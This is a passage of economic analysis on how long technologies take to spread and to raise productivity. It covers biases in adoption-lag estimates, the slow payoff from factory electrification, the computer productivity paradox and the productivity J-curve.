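WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), which draws on Fink and colleagues' estimates, calls the acceleration "striking". Some of it comes from the way researchers collect the data. A study that ends in 2023 cannot contain a lag of more than 14 years for a technology launched in 2009, because any country that takes longer has not adopted yet. This is called truncation, and it can produce an acceleration where none exists. Suppose that for every technology ever invented, adoption lags were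 spread evenly between 0 and 40 years:

| Year of invention | Longest lag that data up to 2023 can contain | True average | Average in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 years | 20 | 20 |
| 1993 | 30 years | 20 | 15 |
| 2009 | 14 years | 20 | 7 |

Comin and Hobijn's estimates seem to leave out the slowest adopters. Their data end in 2003, and they required more than ten years of observations, so a country that started after about 1993 could not enter the sample. The 99th-percentile lag between invention and adoption was 20 years for mobile phones, 19 for personal computers and 11 for the internet. That puts adoption in 1993, 1992 and 1994, all close to the cut-off, so the slowest countries in the sample are probably just the last ones that could qualify for it.

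Comin, Hobijn and Rovito had raised a related problem two years before the working paper. Developing countries seemed to lag much less in mobile phones and computers than in electricity or cars, but they could not tell whether this was "merely the result of right censoring", meaning that the American record for new technologies was too short to reveal a long lag. WIPO makes a correction of this kind elsewhere in its report, where it measures how fast knowledge spreads between countries. It counts only patent citations that come within five years and leaves out the most recent patents, whose citations are incomplete, but it makes no similar adjustment to its chart of adoption lags.

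Still, truncation can't account for the whole trend. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito had figures on internet use in 2002 for 123 countries, but Comin and Hobijn estimated lags for only 60, with an average of 8 years. If those 60 are among the 123 and the other 63 all adopted the internet as late as 2002, 19 years after its invention, the average would be just under 14 years. That is only about a quarter of the 54 years for the telephone.

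The older technologies are also evidence that the decline is real, because countries had a century or more to adopt them before the data ended. The average lag was 118 years for steam and motor ships, 101 for passenger railways, 46 for cars and 34 for passenger aviation. The decline was not steady, though. The lag was 56 years for the telegraph (1835), 54 for the telephone (1876) and 57 for electricity (1882).

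A second bias comes from the choice of technologies. A recent invention can enter the sample only once it has spread to many countries, so the sample favours fast ones at first and slow ones join later. Comin and Mestieri's list included two technologies from the 1950s, a new type of steel furnace and the kidney transplant, each with an average lag of 14 years. Fink and colleagues added solar power, also from the 1950s, with a lag of 56 years, which doubled the decade's average to 28. The electric car similarly raised the average for 1973, the year to which they date it, the mobile phone and the personal computer. Its lag is 37 years, while the other two have lags of 14. Slow technologies from the 1990s and 2000s may still be missing.

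The starting dates differ too. Solar power's lag starts with a laboratory cell and the electric car's with a prototype, while 4G's starts with a commercial launch. WIPO puts the market introduction of solar power at 1983, 29 years after the first cell. Counting from 1983 would make its average lag 27 years, close to the 23 years for wind power, which Fink and colleagues count from the first reliable large turbine. The electric car is harder to date because Americans were driving electric cars around 1900. Counting from then would make its lag about 110 years.

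The technologies with the shortest lags extend something countries already had. 4G is an upgrade of existing mobile networks, run by established operators for people who mostly already owned phones, whereas countries that adopted electricity had to build power stations and grids from nothing. Comin and Hobijn's model separates radically new technologies, such as the first tractor, from new versions of old ones. By that standard, 4G is a new version of the mobile phone, which has an average lag of 14 years. Fink and colleagues find that lags fell by 0.9 percent for each later year of invention before 1990 and by 5.7 percent after that, but the second figure is based only on 2G, 3G and 4G. The data for 2G begin nine years after its launch, and only 23 of the 110 estimates for it were usable.

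So the time to first adoption has probably fallen a lot since the nineteenth century, but by less than the drop from 117 years to 2 suggests, and mainly for technologies that can use networks already in place. Generative AI is the extreme case. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, and truncation can't distort that finding, because almost no countries were left to adopt it late. Fink and colleagues add that the American share of worldwide traffic to generative AI services fell from over 70 percent at launch to about 25 percent within a month. Intensity of use is much less even. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts reported usage in the United States at 18 percent in the information sector and 1.4 percent in construction and agriculture.

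These averages cannot show how often technologies spread at all. Comin and Mestieri started with a database of 104 technologies and kept the 25 with good data from both rich and poor countries, including the early years of their spread. They assumed that these 25 were representative of everything invented in the past two centuries. Fink and colleagues built on the same selection. A technology that stalled in a handful of countries could not meet the data requirement, and it has no adoption lag to average in countries it never reached. The 41-year average would be the same however many such failures there had been.

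## Why did electric motors take forty years to raise factory productivity?

The United States adopted electricity early, but its factories gained little from it for decades. Manufacturers probably first ran machines on electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a paper about why computers had not yet raised productivity, David (1989) observed that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos, or electric generators, were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". By 1919 motors supplied just over half the power driving factory machinery, yet total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year for three decades. It grew by more than 5 percent a year over the next decade.

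Economists who write about what happened inside these factories rely heavily on Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), a history based on the engineering journals of the time. The figures below come from that article and from Devine's longer report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982).

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machinery | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
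|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 77 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

(The electricity shares that Edquist and Henrekson quote come from another series and are slightly lower.) Up to 1919, output per hour rose slowly, and factories needed more and more capital for each unit of output. Between 1919 and 1929, by contrast, factory output grew by 64 percent while hours worked fell by 5 percent and capital grew by only 8 percent.

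### Shafts and belts

In most nineteenth-century factories, one steam engine or water wheel powered every machine. It turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts ran from those down to the machines. In tall buildings, belts also carried power from floor to floor through holes in the ceilings, and fire could spread through the same holes.

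Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts, even if the next step in making a product was at the other end of the building. The building had to be strong enough to carry the shafts. Belts and pulleys filled the space overhead, so cranes could run in few parts of the plant, and workers moved most materials by hand. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and friction consumed between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

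At first, manufacturers who bought electric motors just used them in place of the steam engine to turn the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way in 1895. Small workshops saved money because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel, but large plants usually did better with steam unless they could get cheap water power. Some older factories went on turning their line shafts with motors until the 1960s.

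### A motor for each group of machines

In the 1890s some engineers began to divide machines into groups and give each group its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning a total of about a mile of shafting. A manager could switch off one department while the rest kept working, and a breakdown stopped one shop instead of the whole plant. Builders no longer needed holes in the floors for belts, so many manufacturers paid less for fire insurance.

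Group drive also made factory layouts more flexible, since the short shafts could point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with its shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to run from a single shaft. Manufacturers could put related operations together in one department, which shortened the distance materials travelled. But within each group, the machines still had to line up along a shaft.

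Factories that switched to group drive typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even the largest of these savings cut total costs by less than 1 percent.

### A motor for each machine

The last step was to put a motor on every machine and remove the shafts. Engineers called this unit drive, and it let manufacturers place machines in the order of the work. Cranes could reach any part of the floor, and workers could carry portable power tools to a large piece instead of moving the piece. A motor failure stopped only one machine. Buildings could be lighter and cheaper because the roof no longer held up tons of shafting, and they could spread out on a single storey. A growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts or halting production. The US Government Printing Office found space for forty more presses without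 adding floor area.

Individual motors also ran at steadier speeds than slipping belts, and operators could change speed without leaving their work to shift a belt. In a 1901 summary of manufacturers' experiences, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent, sometimes more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from people who had chosen to present their results to fellow engineers, so they probably overstate the typical gain.

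Unit drive usually cost more to install than group drive. A motor that drives ten machines only has to meet their average load plus a margin, because they rarely all need full power at once. Ten separate motors each have to handle their own machine's maximum load, so a plant with unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Unit drive saved some energy and maintenance, but driving the machinery accounted for only about 5 to 10 percent of production costs. The main benefit was higher output from the same plant. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

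Manufacturers had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit of electricity. When they replaced water wheels with steam engines a few decades earlier, they kept the same shafts and the same kind of building.

No one kept national figures on how many factories used each system, but Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common only after the First World War. One piece of evidence is that factories' power capacity grew at about the same rate as the rest of their capital from 1889 to 1919, but in the 1920s it grew by 47 percent while capital grew by 8 percent. This is what one would expect if factories were switching to a system that needed much more motor capacity.

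### Why the switch took so long

David and Wright think adoption was slow before the 1920s mainly because many manufacturers already owned working factories that were unprofitable to replace. Attaching a motor to the old shafts saved little, and the larger gains required a new layout and often a new building. Devine's figures for steam fit this explanation. Between 1899 and 1909, more than fifteen years after electric power went on sale, factories added 4.0 million horsepower of steam engines that drove machinery directly, almost as much as the 4.1 million horsepower of electric motors they added. Their steam capacity was nearly the same in 1919 as in 1909, and then fell by 40 percent in the 1920s.

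Evidence from Britain partly supports this explanation. According to Edquist and Henrekson, coal mines and cotton mills, which had invested heavily in steam, electrified much more slowly than chemical and engineering firms. But American textile mills switched quickly, and Edquist and Henrekson also cite Jovanovic and Rousseau's finding that the industries quickest to switch had used steam heavily. Existing steam engines therefore did not always hold an industry back. Whether firms were expanding or rebuilding anyway may have mattered more.

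Cheap power also came late. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. Large firms could afford generators, but many small ones could not and often rented space in a building whose owner supplied power from a shared shaft. Power stations became more efficient as they installed steam turbines and served larger areas, burning 7.3 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1902, 3.4 in 1917 and 1.5 in 1932. David and Wright explain that once state governments took over regulation from towns, utilities could build regional networks and attract the investment to pay for them. The real price of electricity fell substantially after 1914–17, and by 1919 purchased power ran 57 percent of factory motor capacity.

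The third obstacle was that few people knew how to build a factory around motors, and the equipment for it barely existed. In the 1890s most engineers advised against individual motors for all but the largest machines. Toolmakers designed machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for individual motors. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Utilities increasingly supplied alternating current, which powered the cheapest and simplest motors, but the speed of these motors was hard to vary. They became much more useful once factories bought specialised machines that did one job at a nearly constant speed.

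Utilities had to teach customers how to use motors as well as supply them with power. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors, with free engineering help to install them properly. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer wrote that it was hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions of a plant.

It is hard to say how much each obstacle contributed to the delay, because they all eased at about the same time. Regional power became cheap during the 1910s, suitable machine tools spread over the same years, and firms invested heavily in new plants in the 1920s. The obstacles also reinforced one another, since toolmakers had little reason to redesign lathes for factories without cheap power, and factory owners had little reason to rebuild until those lathes were available.

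### What else changed in the 1920s

Productivity growth accelerated after 1919 in 13 of the 14 manufacturing groups, and electricity is an obvious candidate for a common cause because every industry used it. In the one exception, transport equipment, productivity growth was still at least average in the 1920s, but it had been exceptionally fast in the previous decade.

The evidence on capital is tied more specifically to electricity. Removing the shafts, putting up lighter buildings and moving materials faster should reduce the capital needed for each unit of output. David and Wright find that capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups in the 1920s, after rising in all 17 in 1899–1909 and in 12 in 1909–19. Capital productivity also improved more in industries that had electrified more.

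But war and then law had also ended mass immigration, and the higher wages that followed could have raised productivity too. David and Wright describe how employers responded by hiring more selectively, while fewer workers left their jobs. These changes and electrification made each other more valuable, so David and Wright do not treat the labor market as a complete alternative explanation. A stoppage was more costly in a fast-moving electrified plant, so experienced and reliable workers were worth more there.

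In the 1920s, industries with faster growth in output per hour also tended to have faster growth in output per unit of capital. If expensive labour had simply led firms to replace workers with machines, output per hour would have risen while output per unit of capital fell. Higher wages could still have raised both by pushing managers to run their plants better, and electricity made that easier.

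The share of the surge credited to electricity also depends on how one classifies other inventions of the period. Ford's moving assembly line spread to other firms in the 1920s, as did automated handling of materials and continuous processes in the chemical industry. David and Wright treat all of these as part of electrification. Ford's Highland Park plant did use both group and unit drive, and many chemical processes depended on purchased electricity, but much of the new handling equipment did not need electricity. Counting these inventions separately gives electricity less credit.

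### How much of the surge came from electricity?

According to Edquist and Henrekson, David studied 15 American industries and found that productivity growth accelerated more in those that added more motor capacity between 1919 and 1929. But the motors accounted for only about 25 percent of the variation in this acceleration between industries.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, ran a similar test with more industries and new productivity estimates that allow for the rising education of the workforce. They also found a link between motors and productivity in the 1920s, but a weaker one than David found, and none in the 1930s. They estimate that total factor productivity in the whole private economy grew 1.63 percent a year in 1919–29. Gains in factories that used motors contributed 0.16 percentage points, and the industries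 that supplied electricity and electrical equipment contributed another 0.07. Together these make up 0.23 points, or about 14 percent of the growth.

The result is similar for factories alone. Manufacturing contributed about three quarters of the 1.63 points, although it made up only a quarter of the economy. The 0.16 points from using motors were about 13 percent of that contribution. Bakker and colleagues attribute most American productivity growth in this period to broader strengths, including an educated workforce, industrial research and strong competition, which drove out inefficient firms.

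These tests could easily understate electricity's effect. They can detect gains only if industries differed, so they would have found nothing if new layouts had raised productivity equally in every industry. Both also measure electrification by the growth of "secondary" motors, which Devine defines as those that ran on power generated inside the plant. These motors made up only 36 percent of factory motor capacity by 1929, and their capacity grew by 81 percent over the decade, compared with 143 percent for motors on purchased power. Total horsepower also doesn't show whether a motor turned an old line shaft or let a manager rearrange the floor.

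The tests might also overstate the effect of motors, because an industry that was growing quickly for some other reason would have built more new plants and filled them with motors. Bakker and colleagues urge caution about their own estimate because economists have no agreed method for measuring gains that spread from one industry to another.

Evidence from Sweden is mixed. Its factories electrified quickly, and labour productivity growth accelerated in 1919–29, as it did in the United States. But Edquist and Henrekson find no clear link between electrification and productivity growth across Swedish industries. Productivity rose fastest in chemicals and in the power and water industry, whereas motor capacity grew most in wood and cork, by 452 percent between 1913 and 1931. This comparison has the same weaknesses as the American ones, so it is only modest evidence against the view that electricity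 raised productivity.

In Finland, electrical equipment contributed 0.4 percentage points of the 3.0 percent annual growth in output in 1900–13 and 1.2 points of the 4.5 percent in 1920–38, about half of the acceleration. Productivity growth picked up in both Finland and Sweden, even though American immigration laws, if anything, kept some of their workers at home. This makes it less likely that the end of mass immigration was the main cause of the American surge.

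### Did individual factories have to wait?

National and industry totals mix factories that had electrified with factories that had not. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron 2025) instead uses records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not, and average wages rose, although the effects on workers were mixed overall. This is good evidence that electricity, or the changes that came with it, made a difference to the plants that adopted it, but better-run firms may have been more likely to electrify.

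Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, use geography to deal with that problem. They follow industries in each American county from 1890 to 1940 and compare places close to early hydroelectric plants with places further away. Cheap power should matter most to industries that already used a lot of energy before electrification, so if electricity raised productivity, being near a plant should have helped those industries more than industries that used little energy. Fiszbein and colleagues find that it did, and that the gains in output per hour were "rapid and long-lasting". Investment and reorganisation also followed quickly. Productivity rose without any increase in employment where firms were initially large, while both output and employment grew where firms were small.

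Fiszbein and colleagues present this as a contradiction of the usual story, in which electricity took decades to pay off, but it contradicts only part of that story. The national delay is beyond serious doubt, since factory productivity grew slowly until 1919 and most factory power was not electric until the late 1910s. The delay could have arisen because each factory needed many years after electrifying to learn how to benefit, or because most factories waited a long time to electrify, even though each benefited quickly once it did. The county data favour the second explanation.

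A rough calculation shows what the second version implies for the national figures. Suppose every factory became 30 percent more productive, the upper end of Crocker's range for unit drive, as soon as it electrified. Given the motor shares in the table at the start of this section, electrification would have added about 0.6 percent a year to manufacturing productivity in 1899–1909, 0.8 percent in 1909–19 and 0.6 percent in 1919–29. Gains of that size could have gone unnoticed within the slow growth before 1919. But they are almost the same in every decade, so they cannot explain why growth jumped to over 5 percent in the 1920s.

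Electricity can explain much of the jump only if its gains were concentrated in that decade, and the spread of unit drive is the best reason to think they were. But even if every American factory had switched to unit drive between 1919 and 1929 and gained 30 percent, that would have raised productivity by only 2.7 percent a year, about half the actual rate. Some factories already had unit drive in 1919 and others still lacked it in 1929, so its true contribution was smaller unless the typical gain was well above 30 percent.

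Electricity's share of the surge was therefore probably between about an eighth, as Bakker and colleagues estimate, and about a half. The rest came from higher wages, better management and inventions that electricity helped along but did not create. If the county evidence is right, manufacturers spent most of the forty years waiting for cheap power and for their old factories to wear out, and much less time learning to use the motors.

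## Did computers repeat the pattern of electricity?

Computers broadly repeated the pattern of electricity. Companies could buy electronic computers from 1951, but American productivity growth did not speed up until about 1995, a delay as long as electricity's. Firms again seem to have gained most when they reorganised their work around the new machines. However, the surge lasted only about nine years, a large part of it came from the industries that made the technology, and most of Europe missed it.

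### Solow's remark and the slump behind it

In July 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox, and David's line about dynamos in 1900 plays on it. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) recalls that the paradox became the leading economic puzzle of the late twentieth century almost overnight.

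American productivity growth was weak as computers spread. By David's figures, total factor productivity grew 1.45 percent a year in 1929–66 but only 0.04 percent a year in 1966–89. Output per hour grew 0.83 percent a year in 1988–96, about 2.25 percentage points slower than in 1950–72. From 1987 to 1993, the amount of computer hardware in use grew about 17 percent a year.

### Four explanations

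Daniel Sichel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, argued that firms had too few computers to affect growth much. In growth accounting, a type of capital contributes its growth rate multiplied by its share of income. Hardware accounted for about 0.9 percent of income and grew 17 percent a year, which adds 0.15 percentage points to growth. Software accounted for 0.7 percent and grew 15 percent, which adds 0.11. Together they could raise growth by only about a quarter of a point. David accepted the arithmetic but pointed out that it did not answer the larger question of why total factor productivity had almost stopped growing.

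Others thought the statistics were missing output. A cash machine lets people withdraw money at midnight, and no statistical agency counts that convenience as extra banking. Zvi Griliches, who had studied hybrid corn, argued in the 1990s that computers were going mostly into industries like banking, where output is hard to measure. But for this to explain the slump, the errors must have grown much worse after 1972. If such industries had gone from 50 to 70 percent of the economy, and official figures had always missed one point of their annual growth, the error would have grown from 0.5 to 0.7 points, while growth in output per hour fell by about 1.75 points. To account for the whole fall, the missed growth in those industries would have to be nearly 9 points a year.

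A third possibility was that computers helped firms take business from one another. A stockbroker with faster machines can trade ahead of a rival, and the rival's loss cancels the gain. If so, individual firms would benefit from computers even if the economy did not. But the first studies, in the 1980s, found no link between computer spending and productivity even within firms, which counts against this explanation of the paradox at that time.

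David had argued since 1989 that the gains from computers would come late, as electricity's had. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) gives a reason to expect this. Computers cut the cost of coordinating people, communicating and processing information, but most firms and institutions took shape when all three were expensive. A firm that adds computers without reorganising is much like a mill owner who attached a motor to the old line shafts. But David did not think success was certain. He warned that firms would spend some of their money on approaches that failed, and that the losses could outweigh the gains for a long time.

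### The acceleration after 1995

Nordhaus (2002) wrote that until the mid-1990s, labour productivity growth seemed stuck at slightly over 1 percent a year, regardless of what happened in computing. Growth then rebounded to close to its pre-1973 rate. In *Information Technology and Productivity*, Oliner and Sichel (2002) estimated how much of the rebound came from information technology, including the semiconductors inside it.

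Economists added the gains from using more computer technology per hour worked to the efficiency gains in the industries that made it, as they do for electricity. They inferred the efficiency gains from prices. If the price of chips falls steeply while input prices stay level, chipmakers must be getting more efficient, or they would go out of business.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
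|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| From using information technology | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| From making it more efficiently | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| From everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Output per hour grew 0.89 percentage points a year faster after 1995 than in the first half of the 1990s. Information technology more than accounts for this increase, since the contribution of everything else fell slightly. Greater use of the technology explains about three fifths of the increase. Most of the improvement in producing the technology came from semiconductors.

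The first column shows that information technology already supplied half of all growth in output per hour during the slump, when Solow made his remark. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, concludes that the real puzzle is why economists expected a larger effect sooner. In the decades before 1995, information technology added about 0.7 points a year to American growth, roughly twice what electricity had added before the 1920s and more than steam had added in Britain. The comparison favours computers somewhat, because statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality but have no such price series for steam engines or electric motors.

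Growth accounting also assumes that every dollar of computer capital earns the normal return, so buying more computers automatically raises their estimated contribution. If companies had wasted half their computer budgets, the estimated contribution from using computers would be the same, and the waste would appear as slower total factor productivity growth under "everything else". That row held steady after 1995, so there is no sign of large-scale waste. But the method can't show that computers caused the growth it credits to them.

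### Did firms that only used computers become more efficient?

In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in almost all of manufacturing, not just among the makers of electrical equipment. If computers had worked the same way, total factor productivity should have accelerated well beyond the makers of chips and computers. Economists disagreed about whether it had. The Chicago Fed (2003), a regional branch of the US central bank, compared four estimates: those of Oliner and Sichel, the president's Council of Economic Advisers, Susanto Basu and colleagues, and Dale Jorgenson and colleagues.

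| Estimate | Periods compared | Acceleration in total factor productivity (points a year) | In industries making information technology | In the rest of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1973–95 and 1995–2002 | 1.21 | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Basu and colleagues | 1990–95 and 1995–2000 | 1.17 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Jorgenson and colleagues | 1990–95 and 1995–2000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
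| Oliner and Sichel | 1991–95 and 1996–2001 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The last column runs from almost nothing to more than a percentage point a year. Some of the spread comes from differences in method. Basu and colleagues, for instance, did not subtract the effect of a more skilled workforce, and the Council tried to remove the effect of the business cycle. The choice of years also matters a great deal. Oliner and Sichel found a larger gain in the rest of the economy when their data stopped in 2000, and adding the recession year 2001 removed much of it. They thought the recession was hiding real gains, and growth stayed strong afterward, which supports their view. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, had argued in 2000 that the boom of the late 1990s was partly cyclical and that firms could not sustain it.

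Computers did much less for factories than electric motors had. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues compared American manufacturing industries that used computers heavily with those that did not, leaving out the industries that made computers. They found little evidence that the heavy users' productivity grew faster after the late 1990s. Where output per hour did rise faster, output was falling and employment was falling even more quickly. If computers had made production cheaper, sales would normally have risen. The study did not cover retailing, wholesaling or finance, where computers may still have brought large gains.

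### Why Europe missed it

European firms could buy the same computers at similar prices, yet productivity growth in Europe slowed. Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer calculated in 2008 that growth in output per hour in the United States rose from 1.2 percent a year in 1973–95 to 2.3 percent in 1995–2006. In the fifteen countries then in the European Union, it fell from 2.4 to 1.5 percent. Much of the difference arose in services such as retailing, wholesaling and business services, where American firms used information technology intensively.

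One answer is that American firms were better at reorganising. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tested this in *Americans Do IT Better* (2012) with data on business establishments in Britain. Establishments owned by American multinationals got more output from their computers than those owned by other multinationals, particularly in the industries behind the American surge. A British establishment's computers became more productive after an American company took it over, but not after another foreign company did. All the establishments were in Britain, so British regulation, wages or geography cannot explain the gap. Bloom and his colleagues trace most of the advantage to tougher management of people, such as promoting and rewarding good performers and dealing quickly with poor ones.

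This is some of the best evidence that computers followed electricity's pattern, because it separates owning the technology from changing how a workplace runs. But it does not show how much of Europe's shortfall came from management. Europe also had smaller computer and chip industries, and in many countries planning laws made it hard to open the large shops where American retailers made their gains.

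### Why it faded

American output per hour grew nearly 3 percent a year in 1995–2004 and about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, according to Syverson's 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group. After nine years at the faster rate, output per hour was about 14 percent higher than it would have been at the slower rate.

Oliner and Sichel had not expected the slowdown. In 2002 they judged that growth of 2 to 2¾ percent a year was sustainable over roughly the next decade, even if chip prices stopped falling as fast as in the late 1990s. They thought a gloomier case was less likely, with growth of 1½ to 1¾ percent as the computer and chip industries shrank back to their early-1990s share of the economy. Growth in the 2010s came closer to that case than to their main range.

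The slowdown began several years before the 2008 financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have started it. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk to an Australian workshop, found that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. In Australia it fell from 2.2 to 1.2 percent a year. The slowdown also affected countries that had never had the computer-driven boom, so the end of that boom is at most part of the cause.

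Gordon regards the surge as a one-off. His book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) argues that computers did less for living standards than running water, electricity and cars did. On his account, firms spent about a decade replacing typewriters and paper files with networked computers, and shops installed barcode scanners. These changes made work more efficient, but a firm can make them only once, and most firms had made them by about 2005.

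Gordon's argument fits the record well up to the end of the 2010s. It explains why growth returned to roughly its old rate while computers went on improving, which a simple story about delayed gains does not. It is weaker as a forecast. The light bulb also gave the economy a one-time lift, but electricity kept raising growth as people found new uses for it. The figures for 1995–2015 cannot show whether later inventions will give computers a second round of uses.

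### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) makes the argument about delay more precise. A firm that adopts a new technology also has to train people, redesign jobs and write new procedures. This complementary investment takes work and creates lasting value, but official statistics do not count most of it as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, when the investment pays off. On a graph, the measurement error is shaped like a J.

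In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers each make $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the ordering system around new software. Sales fall from $10 million to $9 million, so measured output per worker falls by 10 percent. True output has not changed, because the ten workers do $1 million worth of work on the new system each year. When they go back to making goods, the system adds $200,000 a year to sales, a normal 10 percent return on its $2 million cost. Measured output per worker jumps 13 percent, from $90,000 to $102,000, which looks like a productivity boom only because the investment was never recorded as output.

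For the whole economy, the error in measured growth is

$$\text{understatement} = m \times s \times (g_I - g_K)$$

Here $s$ is recorded investment in the technology as a share of output, and $m$ is the unrecorded investment that accompanies each recorded dollar. The growth rate of this investment is $g_I$, and that of the capital stock it has built up is $g_K$. The formula has both growth rates because the statistics leave out new investment, which makes output growth look too slow, and the accumulated stock, which makes input growth look too slow. The two errors cancel when investment and the stock grow at the same rate.

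Suppose firms spend 2 percent of output on software and another $9 on reorganisation for every dollar of software:

| Phase | Growth of investment | Growth of the stock | Measured productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up | 10% | 5% | 0.9 points a year too low |
| Payoff | 3% | 5% | 0.4 points a year too high |
| Steady state | 4% | 4% | Correct |

Large hidden investment is therefore not enough to produce a J-curve. Research and development involves much unrecorded spending, but firms have increased their R&D steadily for decades, so the distortion is negligible. Software spending has often grown faster than the capital stock, and the distortion is large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure by the end of 2017, after correcting for hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software.

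That estimate depends heavily on $m$. Nobody records the hidden spending, so the paper infers its size from the stock market. An earlier study had found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of a company's market value, with a standard error of about $4. If investors price companies correctly, the excess over one dollar reflects the value of training, procedures and other assets that do not appear in the accounts. But a company can also be worth more than its recorded assets because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and either would make the hidden investment look larger than it is. Without data on each firm's software, the paper applied a range of plausible multipliers.

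The J-curve is often said to solve the Solow paradox, but its originators' calculations do not support this. In an earlier draft, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018), the gap between official and corrected productivity became noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark. In the 1980s firms were still spending too little on computers for the hidden investment that went with them to matter much, which is close to Sichel's explanation. The correction also makes growth in 1995–2004 faster than in the official figures, so that boom was not the overshoot at the end of the J. The correction adds less to growth in later years, so it makes the slowdown after 2004 somewhat larger.

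Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the method to listed companies in five countries for 2006–20. They found that official figures understated growth in the United States by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, mostly because of software. The understatement was much smaller in France, Germany and Japan, and only Britain showed something like a complete J, with a dip followed by a gain after 2018. They concluded that firms in continental Europe and Japan were reluctant to pay for reorganisation, which agrees with the evidence from American-owned workplaces in Britain. Their measurements are rough because they estimated each company's software from its industry average and, where a country's result was implausibly low, substituted the five-country average.

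### Can delay excuse any disappointing technology?

Someone who believes in delay can treat slow growth as the dip in the J-curve and fast growth as the payoff. Syverson applies the J-curve to AI in this way, noting that even persistently slow measured growth would not show that AI was having no effect. That is true, but the same argument could defend a technology that will never pay off. Unless its proponents specify what evidence would count against it, the theory gives no reason to treat one disappointing technology as late and another as a failure.

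The 2018 draft proposes that a technology does not qualify as general purpose, at least for the time being, if spending on the technology does not bring substantial hidden investment with it. Lasers, which needed little reorganisation, would probably fail this test. But the test relies on stock prices, which reflect investors' expectations. In 1999 investors put enormous values on internet companies that closed within two years, and a researcher using market values would have counted some of that enthusiasm as hidden investment.

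Evidence from individual firms is harder to dismiss. If reorganisation takes years to pay off, the benefit of buying computers should grow with time, which it would not do if computers were useless. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested this in 2003 using records of 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as expected from other equipment of the same cost. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. Most of these data predate the national acceleration, so an analyst at the time could have seen that computers were benefiting firms that had used them long enough.

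Later events also supported the delay argument. David first made it in 1989, when productivity growth was dismal, and growth recovered six years later. But he gave no date for the recovery, and a forecast that a slump will eventually end is fairly safe.

The J-curve has the same weakness, because its formula gives no date by which the payoff must begin. The payoff begins when investment in the technology grows more slowly than the stock it has built. In the United States, software investment grew faster than the stock for most of the period up to 2019, more than thirty years after Solow's remark. The correction cannot confirm the payoff either, because it calculates the overshoot from investment figures and assumes that the hidden spending earned a normal return. By the 2018 estimates, computer hardware had entered its payoff phase by the 2010s, but measured productivity growth in that decade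 was among the slowest on record. The payoff may have been real but too small to notice, or firms may have wasted some of the money, and the national figures would look the same in both cases.

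## How long is the lag from invention to productivity growth, and has it shortened?

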